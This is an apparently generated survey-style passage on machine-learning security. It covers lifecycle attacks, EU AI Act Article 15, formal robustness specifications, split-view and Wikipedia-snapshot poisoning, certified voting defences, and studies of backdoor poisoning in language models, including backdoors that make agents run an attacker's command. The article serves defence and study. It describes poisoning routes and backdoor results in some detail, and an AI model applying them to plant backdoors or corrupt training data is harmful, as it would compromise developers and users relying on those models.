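# Security Properties Across the Machine Learning Lifecycle: Attacks and Formal Specifications

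## The stages, the attacks and what a formal specification says

In machine learning, a training procedure uses examples to set the numbers that determine how a program behaves. For example, a bank can run a training procedure on several thousand old loan applications and their outcomes to get a model that classifies new applications as "approve" or "refuse". No programmer wrote the rule that the model applies. A learned component is a part of a system produced this way. Learned components now filter spam, detect network intrusions and help to drive cars.

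Each step in making and using such a model gives an attacker something to tamper with. An attacker who can add false records to the bank's archive can influence the model without touching the bank's computers, and someone who can only submit applications can still search for one that will be approved. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks. Formal methods are an older discipline. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have used logic to prove that a program meets its specification, and aircraft makers now use such proofs when they certify flight software. Combining the two fields requires a formal specification, which uses mathematics or logic to state what an attacker must not be able to achieve, precisely enough for a proof or a program to check. The specification depends on a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, wants and may change.

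### Five stages and three kinds of damage

A model passes through five stages: data collection, training, handover to whoever will deploy it (often another firm), deployment, and maintenance, which usually means retraining on newer data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, uses only a training stage and a deployment stage, and classifies supply-chain attacks separately. Five stages are more useful here because different people tend to control them, and the people who run the model have little reason to rely on a promise from the people who collected the data unless they can check it.

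Integrity fails when attackers get outputs they choose, confidentiality fails when they learn about the training data or the model's inner workings, and availability fails when legitimate users can no longer get useful answers in time. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applied these three categories from computer security to the whole machine learning pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues keep them but call confidentiality "privacy", and for generative models they add misuse, in which a user gets around restrictions the developer built in.

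| Stage | Integrity | Confidentiality | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning | Poisoned data that prepare a later leak | Poisoning that ruins accuracy in general |
| Training | Altered training code, hostile updates in joint training | Side channels on the training hardware | Hostile updates that ruin accuracy |
| Handover | A backdoor or hostile code in the delivered model | An insider who leaks the model | A delivered model that fails broadly |
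| Deployment | Evasion, prompt injection | Membership inference, data reconstruction, model extraction | Energy-latency attacks |
| Maintenance | Poisoning through data gathered in use | The deployment attacks again, on each new version | Slow loss of accuracy through hostile data |

Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It can make the bank's model useless, or only make it approve a loan for one particular applicant. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs, since the attacker has to plant the pattern first and present it afterwards.

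Evasion attacks alter an input to the finished model, without changing the model, so that its output is wrong. Prompt injection is a related attack on language models in which the attacker places instructions in text that the model will process. Most attacks on confidentiality also happen at deployment, and many require only the ability to send queries. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training set, data reconstruction recovers what the records contained, and model extraction recovers information about the model itself. Energy-latency attacks also require only the ability to send queries. The attacker chooses inputs that increase the model's computing time.

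Maintenance repeats the data-collection stage under worse conditions. A spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail, for example, gets some of its training data from spammers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in 2016 that attacks through training data were already common in spam and intrusion detection, where an attacker can shift the model a little at a time. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, suggests computing a candidate model from each new batch of data, comparing it with the current model on held-out data, and discarding both the candidate and the batch if performance changes too much. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker can still shift the model gradually by keeping each change below the limit.

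The columns of the table are not independent in real systems. In another of Papernot's examples, a network controller relies on a learned component to detect intrusions. An attacker who corrupts the component's outputs violates its integrity and may bring down the whole network. The model also depends on the system around it, since it can only be as secure as the computer that hosts it.

A model can produce a wrong output without being attacked. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes from natural ones, such as a shift in the input population. The bank's model may go wrong because of a recession, for example. A security property, however, has to hold against an attacker who deliberately searches for the application on which the model fails worst.

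### The attack list in European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the lifecycle. Its fifth paragraph lists attacks, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises as data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches. Data poisoning belongs to data collection. Model poisoning, as the article uses the term, concerns pre-trained components that a developer obtains from someone else, so it belongs to handover. Adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, and most confidentiality breaches belong to deployment. The list doesn't include attacks aimed directly at availability, but the paragraph's general duty of resilience is broad enough to cover them because it extends to attempts to alter a system's performance.

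Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. An amending regulation, the "AI Omnibus", entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives the same dates for the article itself. The National Law Review counts credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the article will apply to the bank's loan model from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A system already on the market before the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

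The article does not state a property that a proof tool could check. It requires providers to take measures "where appropriate", and those measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. That wording may be sensible in a law that covers so many kinds of system, but it is not precise enough for a theorem prover. A European standard on AI cybersecurity is in draft, and its scope, as given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* entry, repeats the article's list of attacks almost word for word. Someone still has to decide, for each system, which changes by an attacker count and what must remain true under them.

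### Specifying a model when nobody knows the right answers

For an ordinary program the ideal is a full functional specification, a statement of the correct output for every input. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes close to the ideal: its makers proved, with a proof assistant checking each step, that the compiled program behaves as the source program does, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour. Nobody can do this for the loan model, because nobody has a formula for a good borrower. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, point out that machine learning is attractive exactly where explicit programming is difficult or impossible. A bank that could write the specification would hardly need the training data. (There are exceptions. ACAS Xu, an early prototype for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, consists of neural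 networks that approximate an existing exact model, and that model can serve as the specification.)

A high score on test data does not fill the gap. The standard guarantee of learning theory, "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, concerns the expected loss r, which is the average error over the probability distribution that the examples come from. If h* is the best model in the family under consideration and ĥ the one that training finds, the guarantee reads

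Pr( |r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a small tolerance ε and a small failure probability δ, where the probability is over the draw of the training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues draw the uncomfortable consequence. Since r is an average, improbable inputs hardly count, and in the extreme case a model could have an accuracy of 100% while misclassifying a great many inputs whose probability is zero. An attacker is free to submit precisely those. The guarantee also presupposes that training data and later inputs come from the same distribution, and most attacks work by breaking that assumption.

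A classifier also usually has no way to abstain. Papernot imagines an insurer's model with three possible outputs: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of a patient who is only nearsighted, the model must still output one of the three. Nobody has specified which inputs have a correct answer among the model's outputs.

Security properties can be specified without knowing the correct outputs, because they compare outputs with one another or keep them within limits. Formal methods have taken this approach before. Astrée, a program analyser that aircraft makers use, proves that C code never divides by zero or reads beyond the end of an array, and it needs no specification of what the aircraft is supposed to do. For a learned component, the property usually requires a stated condition to hold for every change in the perturbation set, which contains all the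 changes to data or inputs that the threat model allows the attacker.

In symbols, let D be the dataset, M the training procedure, and θ = M(D) the parameters that training produces. The model's output on an input x is f(x, θ). Let T be the perturbation set, so that T(x) contains every input into which the attacker can turn x, and T(D) every dataset into which the attacker can turn D. Training normally involves random choices, such as the order of the records, so θ is strictly speaking a random draw; fixing the random seed turns M into an ordinary function. Resistance to evasion at the input x then becomes

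for every x′ in T(x): f(x′, θ) = f(x, θ)

and resistance to poisoning, again for one input x, becomes

for every D′ in T(D): f(x, M(D′)) = f(x, M(D)).

The two lines look alike but are very different to check. In the evasion property, θ is fixed and M no longer appears, so the checker deals with one finished function. The poisoning property has the whole training procedure inside the "for every". If the attacker can delete any ten records out of a thousand, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible datasets, and the bank would have to train a model on each to test the property by brute force.

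The notation also covers the six capabilities by which Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers. Control of training data is written as T(D), and control of test inputs as T(x). A limit on labels shrinks T(D), so the attacker may edit an old loan record but not the decision attached to it. An attacker with control of the model changes θ directly, and one with control of the source code replaces M. An attacker with query access only picks inputs and reads outputs, which changes nothing in the formulas, so the specification has to bound what the attacker can learn.

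NIST's taxonomy also distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the system fully, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it. This distinction does not matter for a property that holds for every change in T, because even an attacker who knows θ exactly can only choose a change in T. The property may not hold for changes outside T. For example, a proof that covers only deleted records gives no protection against inserted ones.

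### Four logical forms

The simplest specifications concern one run of the model at a time. For example, "an applicant with no income never gets a loan" means that f(x, θ) = refuse for every x with zero income, and a single approval of such an applicant refutes it. Local robustness requires that small changes to a given input x leave the predicted class unchanged. It also belongs here because x is fixed, which makes f(x, θ) a constant that the output for each changed input can be checked against.

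Now suppose the bank demands that raising an applicant's income must never turn approval into refusal. In symbols, for all x and x′ that agree in everything except income, where x′ has the higher income,

if f(x, θ) = approve, then f(x′, θ) = approve.

Suppose the model approves an applicant who earns 42,000 euros and refuses an otherwise identical applicant who earns 43,000. Either decision might be reasonable on its own, so an auditor would have to see both to find the violation. A property is k-safety if any violation of it can be shown by comparing at most k runs, and in this case k is 2. Noninterference, which requires that changing one party's data does not change what another party observes, is also a 2-safety property.

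A checker built for single runs can handle a 2-safety property by treating two copies of the model, fed related inputs, as one larger model. This is hard because the property covers all applicants, not just those similar to one applicant. Urban and Miné give figures for a related property, that the classification must not depend on inputs the user has marked as sensitive, such as sex or age. Urban and others had checked this property with a different technique, on datasets that included credit data. The size of the input region mattered more than the size of the network. The analysis could take a few days over the full input space of a network with 20 hidden neurons, but it took about three hours on a fraction of the input space of a network with 1,280 hidden neurons.

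Some requirements involve an attacker who asks questions, combines the answers and makes a guess. Cryptographers express these as a security game, a contest that no permitted attacker may win more often than a stated bound. For the bank's training data, a referee could toss a fair coin and train the model on D if it lands heads, or on D without one particular borrower's record if it lands tails. The attacker queries the model and then guesses how the coin landed. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the definition requires that no permitted attacker wins with probability above ½ + ε. The threat model defines which attackers are permitted, for instance by limiting their queries or computing time. The specification now quantifies over attack strategies, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it is much harder to establish by search.

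A probability bound limits how often something may go wrong or how far apart two probabilities may be. Examples are the PAC guarantee and differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of a training algorithm's outputs. The bound in a security game is also a statement about probability, but it is quantified over attackers. Unlike a k-safety property, a probability bound has no finite counterexample, so a thousand bad runs can make it very implausible but cannot disprove it.

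The meaning of any such bound depends on whether the probability is over the training data, the random choices inside M, or noise added to the model's answers. Suppose a defence adds fresh noise to every answer and fails with probability 1 in 1,000. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If only training is random, repeating the attack doesn't help, but a bank whose training produced a vulnerable θ keeps it until it retrains.

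### Sound and complete checks

A method is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if it can prove every true property in its scope, given enough time. A certificate is the guarantee that a sound method returns for one model, training run or prediction. Trying any number of known attacks without success does not yield a certificate, because an untried member of T could still succeed.

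No tool can decide for every program whether it is correct; this follows from Rice's theorem, a classical result about the limits of computation. Urban and Miné conclude that a sound tool has to give up full automation, generality or completeness. A trained network with fixed weights and no feedback loops is a much simpler object than an arbitrary program, and for many such networks sound and complete methods do exist. The cheaper methods sacrifice completeness, and interval arithmetic is the plainest of them. It replaces each number by a range that is certain to contain it:

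if u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d], then u + v lies in [a + c, b + d].

An analyser can pass such ranges through a network layer by layer to get a range for the output. In a toy loan model, two neurons both carry the same quantity u, between 0 and 1, and the score is 3u − 2u. The true score is u, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 3] for the first term and [−2, 0] for the second, which add up to [−2, 3] for the score. This range contains every possible score, so the method is sound. But it cannot prove that the score is never negative, even though this is true, and such a failure is called a false alarm.

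The cause is that intervals do not represent how two quantities are related. This is a serious limitation for the income property, whose premise is that one applicant earns more than the other and is identical in every other respect. Separate intervals for the two applicants cannot express that relation. Abstractions that retain linear relations between variables, such as polyhedra, can express it, but they require far more computation.

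Complete methods usually pass the question to a solver. The question can be written as a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a network whose neurons compute max(0, z), each neuron gets a variable that is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on. The checker encodes the permitted inputs, the arithmetic of each layer and the negation of the desired property, and the solver searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, an input on which the model violates the property. If there is no solution, the property holds. SMT solvers, which handle logical constraints, use much the same encoding. In the worst case the search has to go through every combination of neurons that are on and off, and the problem is NP-complete. In 2021 Urban and Miné reported that complete methods generally needed several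 hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons.

Soundness is also conditional. Most of the complete methods in that review assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the proofs apply to an idealised version of the deployed network. Engineers of aircraft software handle such conditions by using one tool to prove what another assumes. They use Frama-C to prove properties of single functions, assuming that the program contains no invalid pointers, and Astrée to check that assumption over the whole program. CompCert then ensures that properties of the source code also hold for the binary, provided the source has no undefined behaviour, which Astrée also checks. An equivalent for machine learning would need a chain of proofs from the collected data through M to the deployed f.

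### Where the checks are and where they are missing

Urban and Miné found no such chain in 2021. The large majority of the methods they reviewed applied to trained models, mostly neural networks. For training, they found little except robust training, which aims at models that tolerate altered inputs, and they knew of no work on wider goals. For data preparation, they knew of only one published framework, by Urban and Müller, which detects input data that a program never uses, and one unpublished analysis that infers what a program assumes about its data. They considered data preparation the most fragile part of the pipeline. Programmers treat the code that gathers and cleans data as throwaway and test it poorly, and mistakes in it can go unnoticed because the final model still gives plausible answers. The tools they listed as still to be built include methods to track at least the data part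 of provenance, which is the record of the data, code and settings that produced a model.

Writing for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues say that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that many defences are used because they appear to work. They contrast this a little too sharply with modern cryptography, since most deployed cryptography is secure only against attackers with limited computing power and rests on unproven assumptions about hard problems. Still, cryptographers state those assumptions and prove what follows from them. Even without a security proof for a learning algorithm, it may be possible to certify one model against one set of perturbations, which is a narrower guarantee.

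The most recent survey of formal methods in this area is Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (2026). They searched four digital libraries for work from 2020 to June 2025, found 916 papers and kept 46. They sorted these into eight groups, from methods that compute the range of a network's outputs to monitors for running systems. They found persistent gaps in scaling to large models, integration with training and validation under real conditions. For comparison, Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 preprints on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

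The two numbers measure different things, and 46 depends partly on how Newcomb and Ochoa searched. They required the words "formal methods" or "formal verification", so their search could miss a paper that proves a robustness bound and calls it certification. They also excluded articles on cybersecurity because their subject was safe rather than secure machine learning. Proofs about poisoned datasets, planted backdoors or leaked records were therefore outside the survey's scope, and its count cannot show how many of them exist.

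## Tampering with training data collected from the web

Unlike the bank with the loan model, which owns its archive of applications, developers of large image and language models train mostly on material from websites that belong to other people. Until 2023, most researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could change part of such a dataset and examined the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption and found that an outsider could get changes into the dataset cheaply.

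### Why a list of addresses does not fix the data

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and redistributing them raises copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainers publish only the list. Each developer downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years later.

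The list stays the same, but whoever controls a site decides what its addresses deliver. If the owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone can take it over, along with every address in the dataset that leads to it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. The attacker cannot alter the captions, which are part of the list.

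"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten datasets in 2022 and 2023. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, and more than 0.6% in the most exposed one. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it was released, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the addresses.

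An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every request for an image with an error message, and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested whether so few images would have an effect by training a model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They tried to make the model assign one particular image to a class of the attacker's choice, and succeeded in 60% of attempts. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, succeeded in more than 90%. The replaced images needed suitable captions, so the researchers chose them from domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000.

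The researchers found no sign of a real attack of this kind. They looked for domains that had changed both their owner and their images since the dataset's release. They found none in LAION-400M and one in Google's Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M). That domain's new owner was only showing advertisements.

### Comparing each item with the reviewed version

The property that split-view poisoning violates is easy to state. Let xᵢ be the item that the maintainer saw at address i, and xᵢ′ what the developer later downloads from it. Then

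for every item i used in training: xᵢ′ = xᵢ.

The developer doesn't have xᵢ to compare with the download, so they compare hashes instead. A cryptographic hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single pixel produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. The maintainer publishes hᵢ = H(xᵢ) next to each address, and the developer discards every download for which H(xᵢ′) differs from hᵢ. This check is sound as long as SHA-256 remains secure and the published hashes are genuine. It requires no knowledge of machine learning, and publishers can similarly protect the files of a finished model by signing their hashes.

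Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of the image contents: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-verification option to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

A published hash helps only if someone checks it. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, have no hashes.

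Developers also have a good reason to leave the check off, because websites often resize, crop and re-encode their images, and each of these harmless edits changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 copy of CC3M, 2.9 million were still online at the same addresses in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on the check would have kept only a third of the dataset, almost certainly without stopping a single attack. The check correctly detects that the files have changed, but the developer only wants to rule out malicious changes. No one knows how to write that weaker property as an equation.

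Perceptual hashes tolerate resizing because they give similar pictures the same or nearly the same value. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that keeps the perceptual hash of the original. The perceptual hashes included with COYO-700M can therefore confirm innocent edits but cannot keep out a deliberate attacker.

The property also permits omissions. An attacker who owns a domain can no longer replace an image, but can still remove it from the training data by making it fail the check.

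A more basic limit is that a matching hash is no evidence that the original item was harmless, and no person looks at most of the billions of items. The same paper describes a second attack that shows this limit. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a fixed schedule, and developers train on them. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot process will reach an article can insert a false passage just beforehand. Editors may remove the passage within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. Every developer who later downloads that snapshot would receive the false passage, and the hash would still match.

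Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They add that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below that. They propose delaying each snapshot and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would, they estimate, raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. A delay would still let some malicious edits through, and it wouldn't help with the open web, which has no moderators to make corrections.

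### Letting many models vote

If some bad items will reach the training set, a developer can ask for a guarantee that up to n changes to the data will not affect the prediction on an input x. This is the poisoning property with T(D) containing every dataset D′ for which |D ⊖ D′| ≤ n, where D ⊖ D′ is the set of items in exactly one of the two datasets. Inserting or deleting an item counts as one change, and altering an item counts as two, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one.

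Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid retraining on every possible D′ by choosing a training procedure M for which the property can be checked by counting votes. They divide the training data into k non-overlapping groups, train a separate model on each group, and let the k models vote on every input. An item's group must depend only on the item's content. If it depended on the item's position in the file, inserting one item at the top would shift everything below it and could change all the groups. Training must also be repeatable, so each model gets its items in sorted order and uses a fixed random seed.

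Suppose the bank trains 50 models like this, and on one application 32 vote to refuse and 18 to approve. A record that somebody inserts into the archive or deletes from it belongs to one group and can affect one model. In the worst case that model switches from "refuse" to "approve", which reduces the lead of 14 by two. After six changes the vote stands at 26 to 24, and the answer is still "refuse". A seventh can make it 25 to 25. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the certificate for this application is seven if "refuse" comes first in that order and six if it does not. In general, with v₁ votes for the winner and v₂ for a rival, the number of tolerated changes is

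ρ(x) = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. When there are several rivals, the smallest result counts.

A certificate that tolerates six changes covers six inserted records but only three altered ones, because altering a record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. The hash check also reduces this count. If an attacker tries to replace an image and the check rejects the replacement, the training set has only lost one item, which counts as one change instead of two.

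The proof uses nothing about neural networks. It assumes that a single bad record gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on it, which is pessimistic but makes the result valid for any learning method and any attack. It also applies to data that somebody has already poisoned. The bank only has the archive as it stands, but the count of changes is the same in both directions. If the clean archive differs from the present one by at most six records, training on the clean archive would have given the same answer. (That answer may still be wrong, of course.)

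The guarantee also covers backdoors, because an input containing the trigger is just another x. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data.

The method reduces accuracy because each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). In the table, "tolerated changes" is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. Training time is the time to train one model on one graphics processor, multiplied by the number of models.

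| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Tolerated changes | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 5 hours |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
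| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, the best median is nine changes out of 50,000 images, and using more models makes it worse because badly trained models disagree, which shrinks the leads. The training time is modest and the models can train in parallel, but in use every input has to pass through all of them.

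Results are much better if the attacker can only change labels. Every model can then use all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided into separate groups, one for each model. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89.02% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels.

Later work has improved the certificates without changing the basic idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller pieces and uses each piece to train several models, which raises the number of tolerated changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least m clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N. If so, voting among models that learn as efficiently as the task allows is already within a constant factor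 of the best possible defence, and further rearranging the data may gain little.

The assumption about single models is pessimistic, so the guarantees can be strengthened. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels it takes to flip each model's vote and includes this in the count. With robust models, a few large groups then give stronger guarantees than many small ones. So far the calculation works only for changed labels and very wide networks.

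### How many changes to allow for

The certificate holds for a number n that someone must choose. Researchers used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. For a large language model, that is an enormous amount of text, so the attack looked less practical as models grew.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged this. The researchers, from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed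 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The share of poisoned data also hardly mattered in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

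A fixed count suits the voting method because the method's certificate is also a count. But the figure of 250 is not universal. Anthropic's summary limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training used to make assistants. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

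*SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs testing a backdoor that makes a model misuse its software tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but more were needed. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded only from about 1,000. The number needed evidently depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. The scaling exponents derived in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also differ between training regimes, which is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating.

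Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion. With a different kind of trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

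That experiment used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still misbehaved some of the time when only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned, but Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of these lower rates. Their datasets were all the same size, so the number and share of poisoned tokens rose and fell together, and we cannot tell from the results which of the two matters.

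*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The poison used no trigger and nudged models towards preferring one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data contain plenty of text that bears on general preferences but hardly ever contain a backdoor's trigger, so models have more chance to unlearn a preference than a backdoor. Nobody has tested this directly.

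All these counts measure how much poison an attack needs, but a developer choosing n also needs to know how much an attacker can get into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated this for attacks through website comment sections. They found comment systems on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a public web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives the share of pages through which an attacker could get a comment into the training data, about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the training data would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The 0.13% figure is probably an overestimate, because it treats every page with a comment system as open to the attacker, and many sites require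 a login or moderate comments.

So 250 is a plausible minimum for n, which is far more inserted documents than voting can protect a large language model against. Tolerating 250 requires the winning answer to lead by 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models. Dividing the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which would be of little use.

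Voting is more realistic for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and the expensive part of training is already done. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests it with 20 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on its own part of a dataset of human preferences. By the formula above, 20 voters can certify robustness to at most ten changes. The test attack altered 10% of the dataset, far more than ten changes, and still mostly failed. In the low-randomness setting, it succeeded between 9% and 36% of the time against a single model, depending on the topic, and less than 3% of the time against the vote. These results cover only one attack, and a better one might succeed more often.

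Developers who must train a single model on all their data would need a certificate for an unmodified training run. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) shows how to compute such certificates, but for smaller models than voting can handle.

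## Bounding what tampered samples can do to a training run

When a developer trains a single model on all the data, one bad record can shift every parameter, and each later training step starts from the shifted values. A certificate must therefore account for this influence across the whole run. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method of *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, which encloses every set of parameters that training could produce.

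### The property and the attacker's options

In the notation used so far, they want to prove that

for every D′ in T(D): if θ′ = M(D′), then P(θ′).

P is whatever the developer wants to be true of the trained model. If P(θ′) is f(x, θ′) = f(x, θ), this is the poisoning property again, and a prediction that satisfies it is certified stable. If P requires the correct answer on x, the prediction is certified correct. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which the method can prove this. P can also bound an average, such as the model's error over a test set.

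The perturbation set T(D) comes in two main versions. Under bounded change, the attacker picks up to n examples, moves the input of each by at most ε and moves its label by at most ν. Setting ε to zero leaves an attacker who can only falsify labels, such as a dishonest annotator. Under arbitrary replacement, the attacker removes a set S of up to n examples and puts equally many new ones in their place:

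D′ = (D \ S) ∪ S′, where |S| = |S′| ≤ n.

An attacker who buys an expired domain and serves new images from it is closer to the second version. In both versions the attacker knows the data, the model and every detail of the training run, so the guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

Checking this property exactly is harder than checking a finished network. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) cites a proof that computing tight bounds on the trained model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Most methods therefore compute bounds that are sound but loose.

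### Enclosing every reachable parameter

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The training program takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

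θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − α · (average gradient over batch t).

The number α is the learning rate, and one pass through all the data is an epoch.

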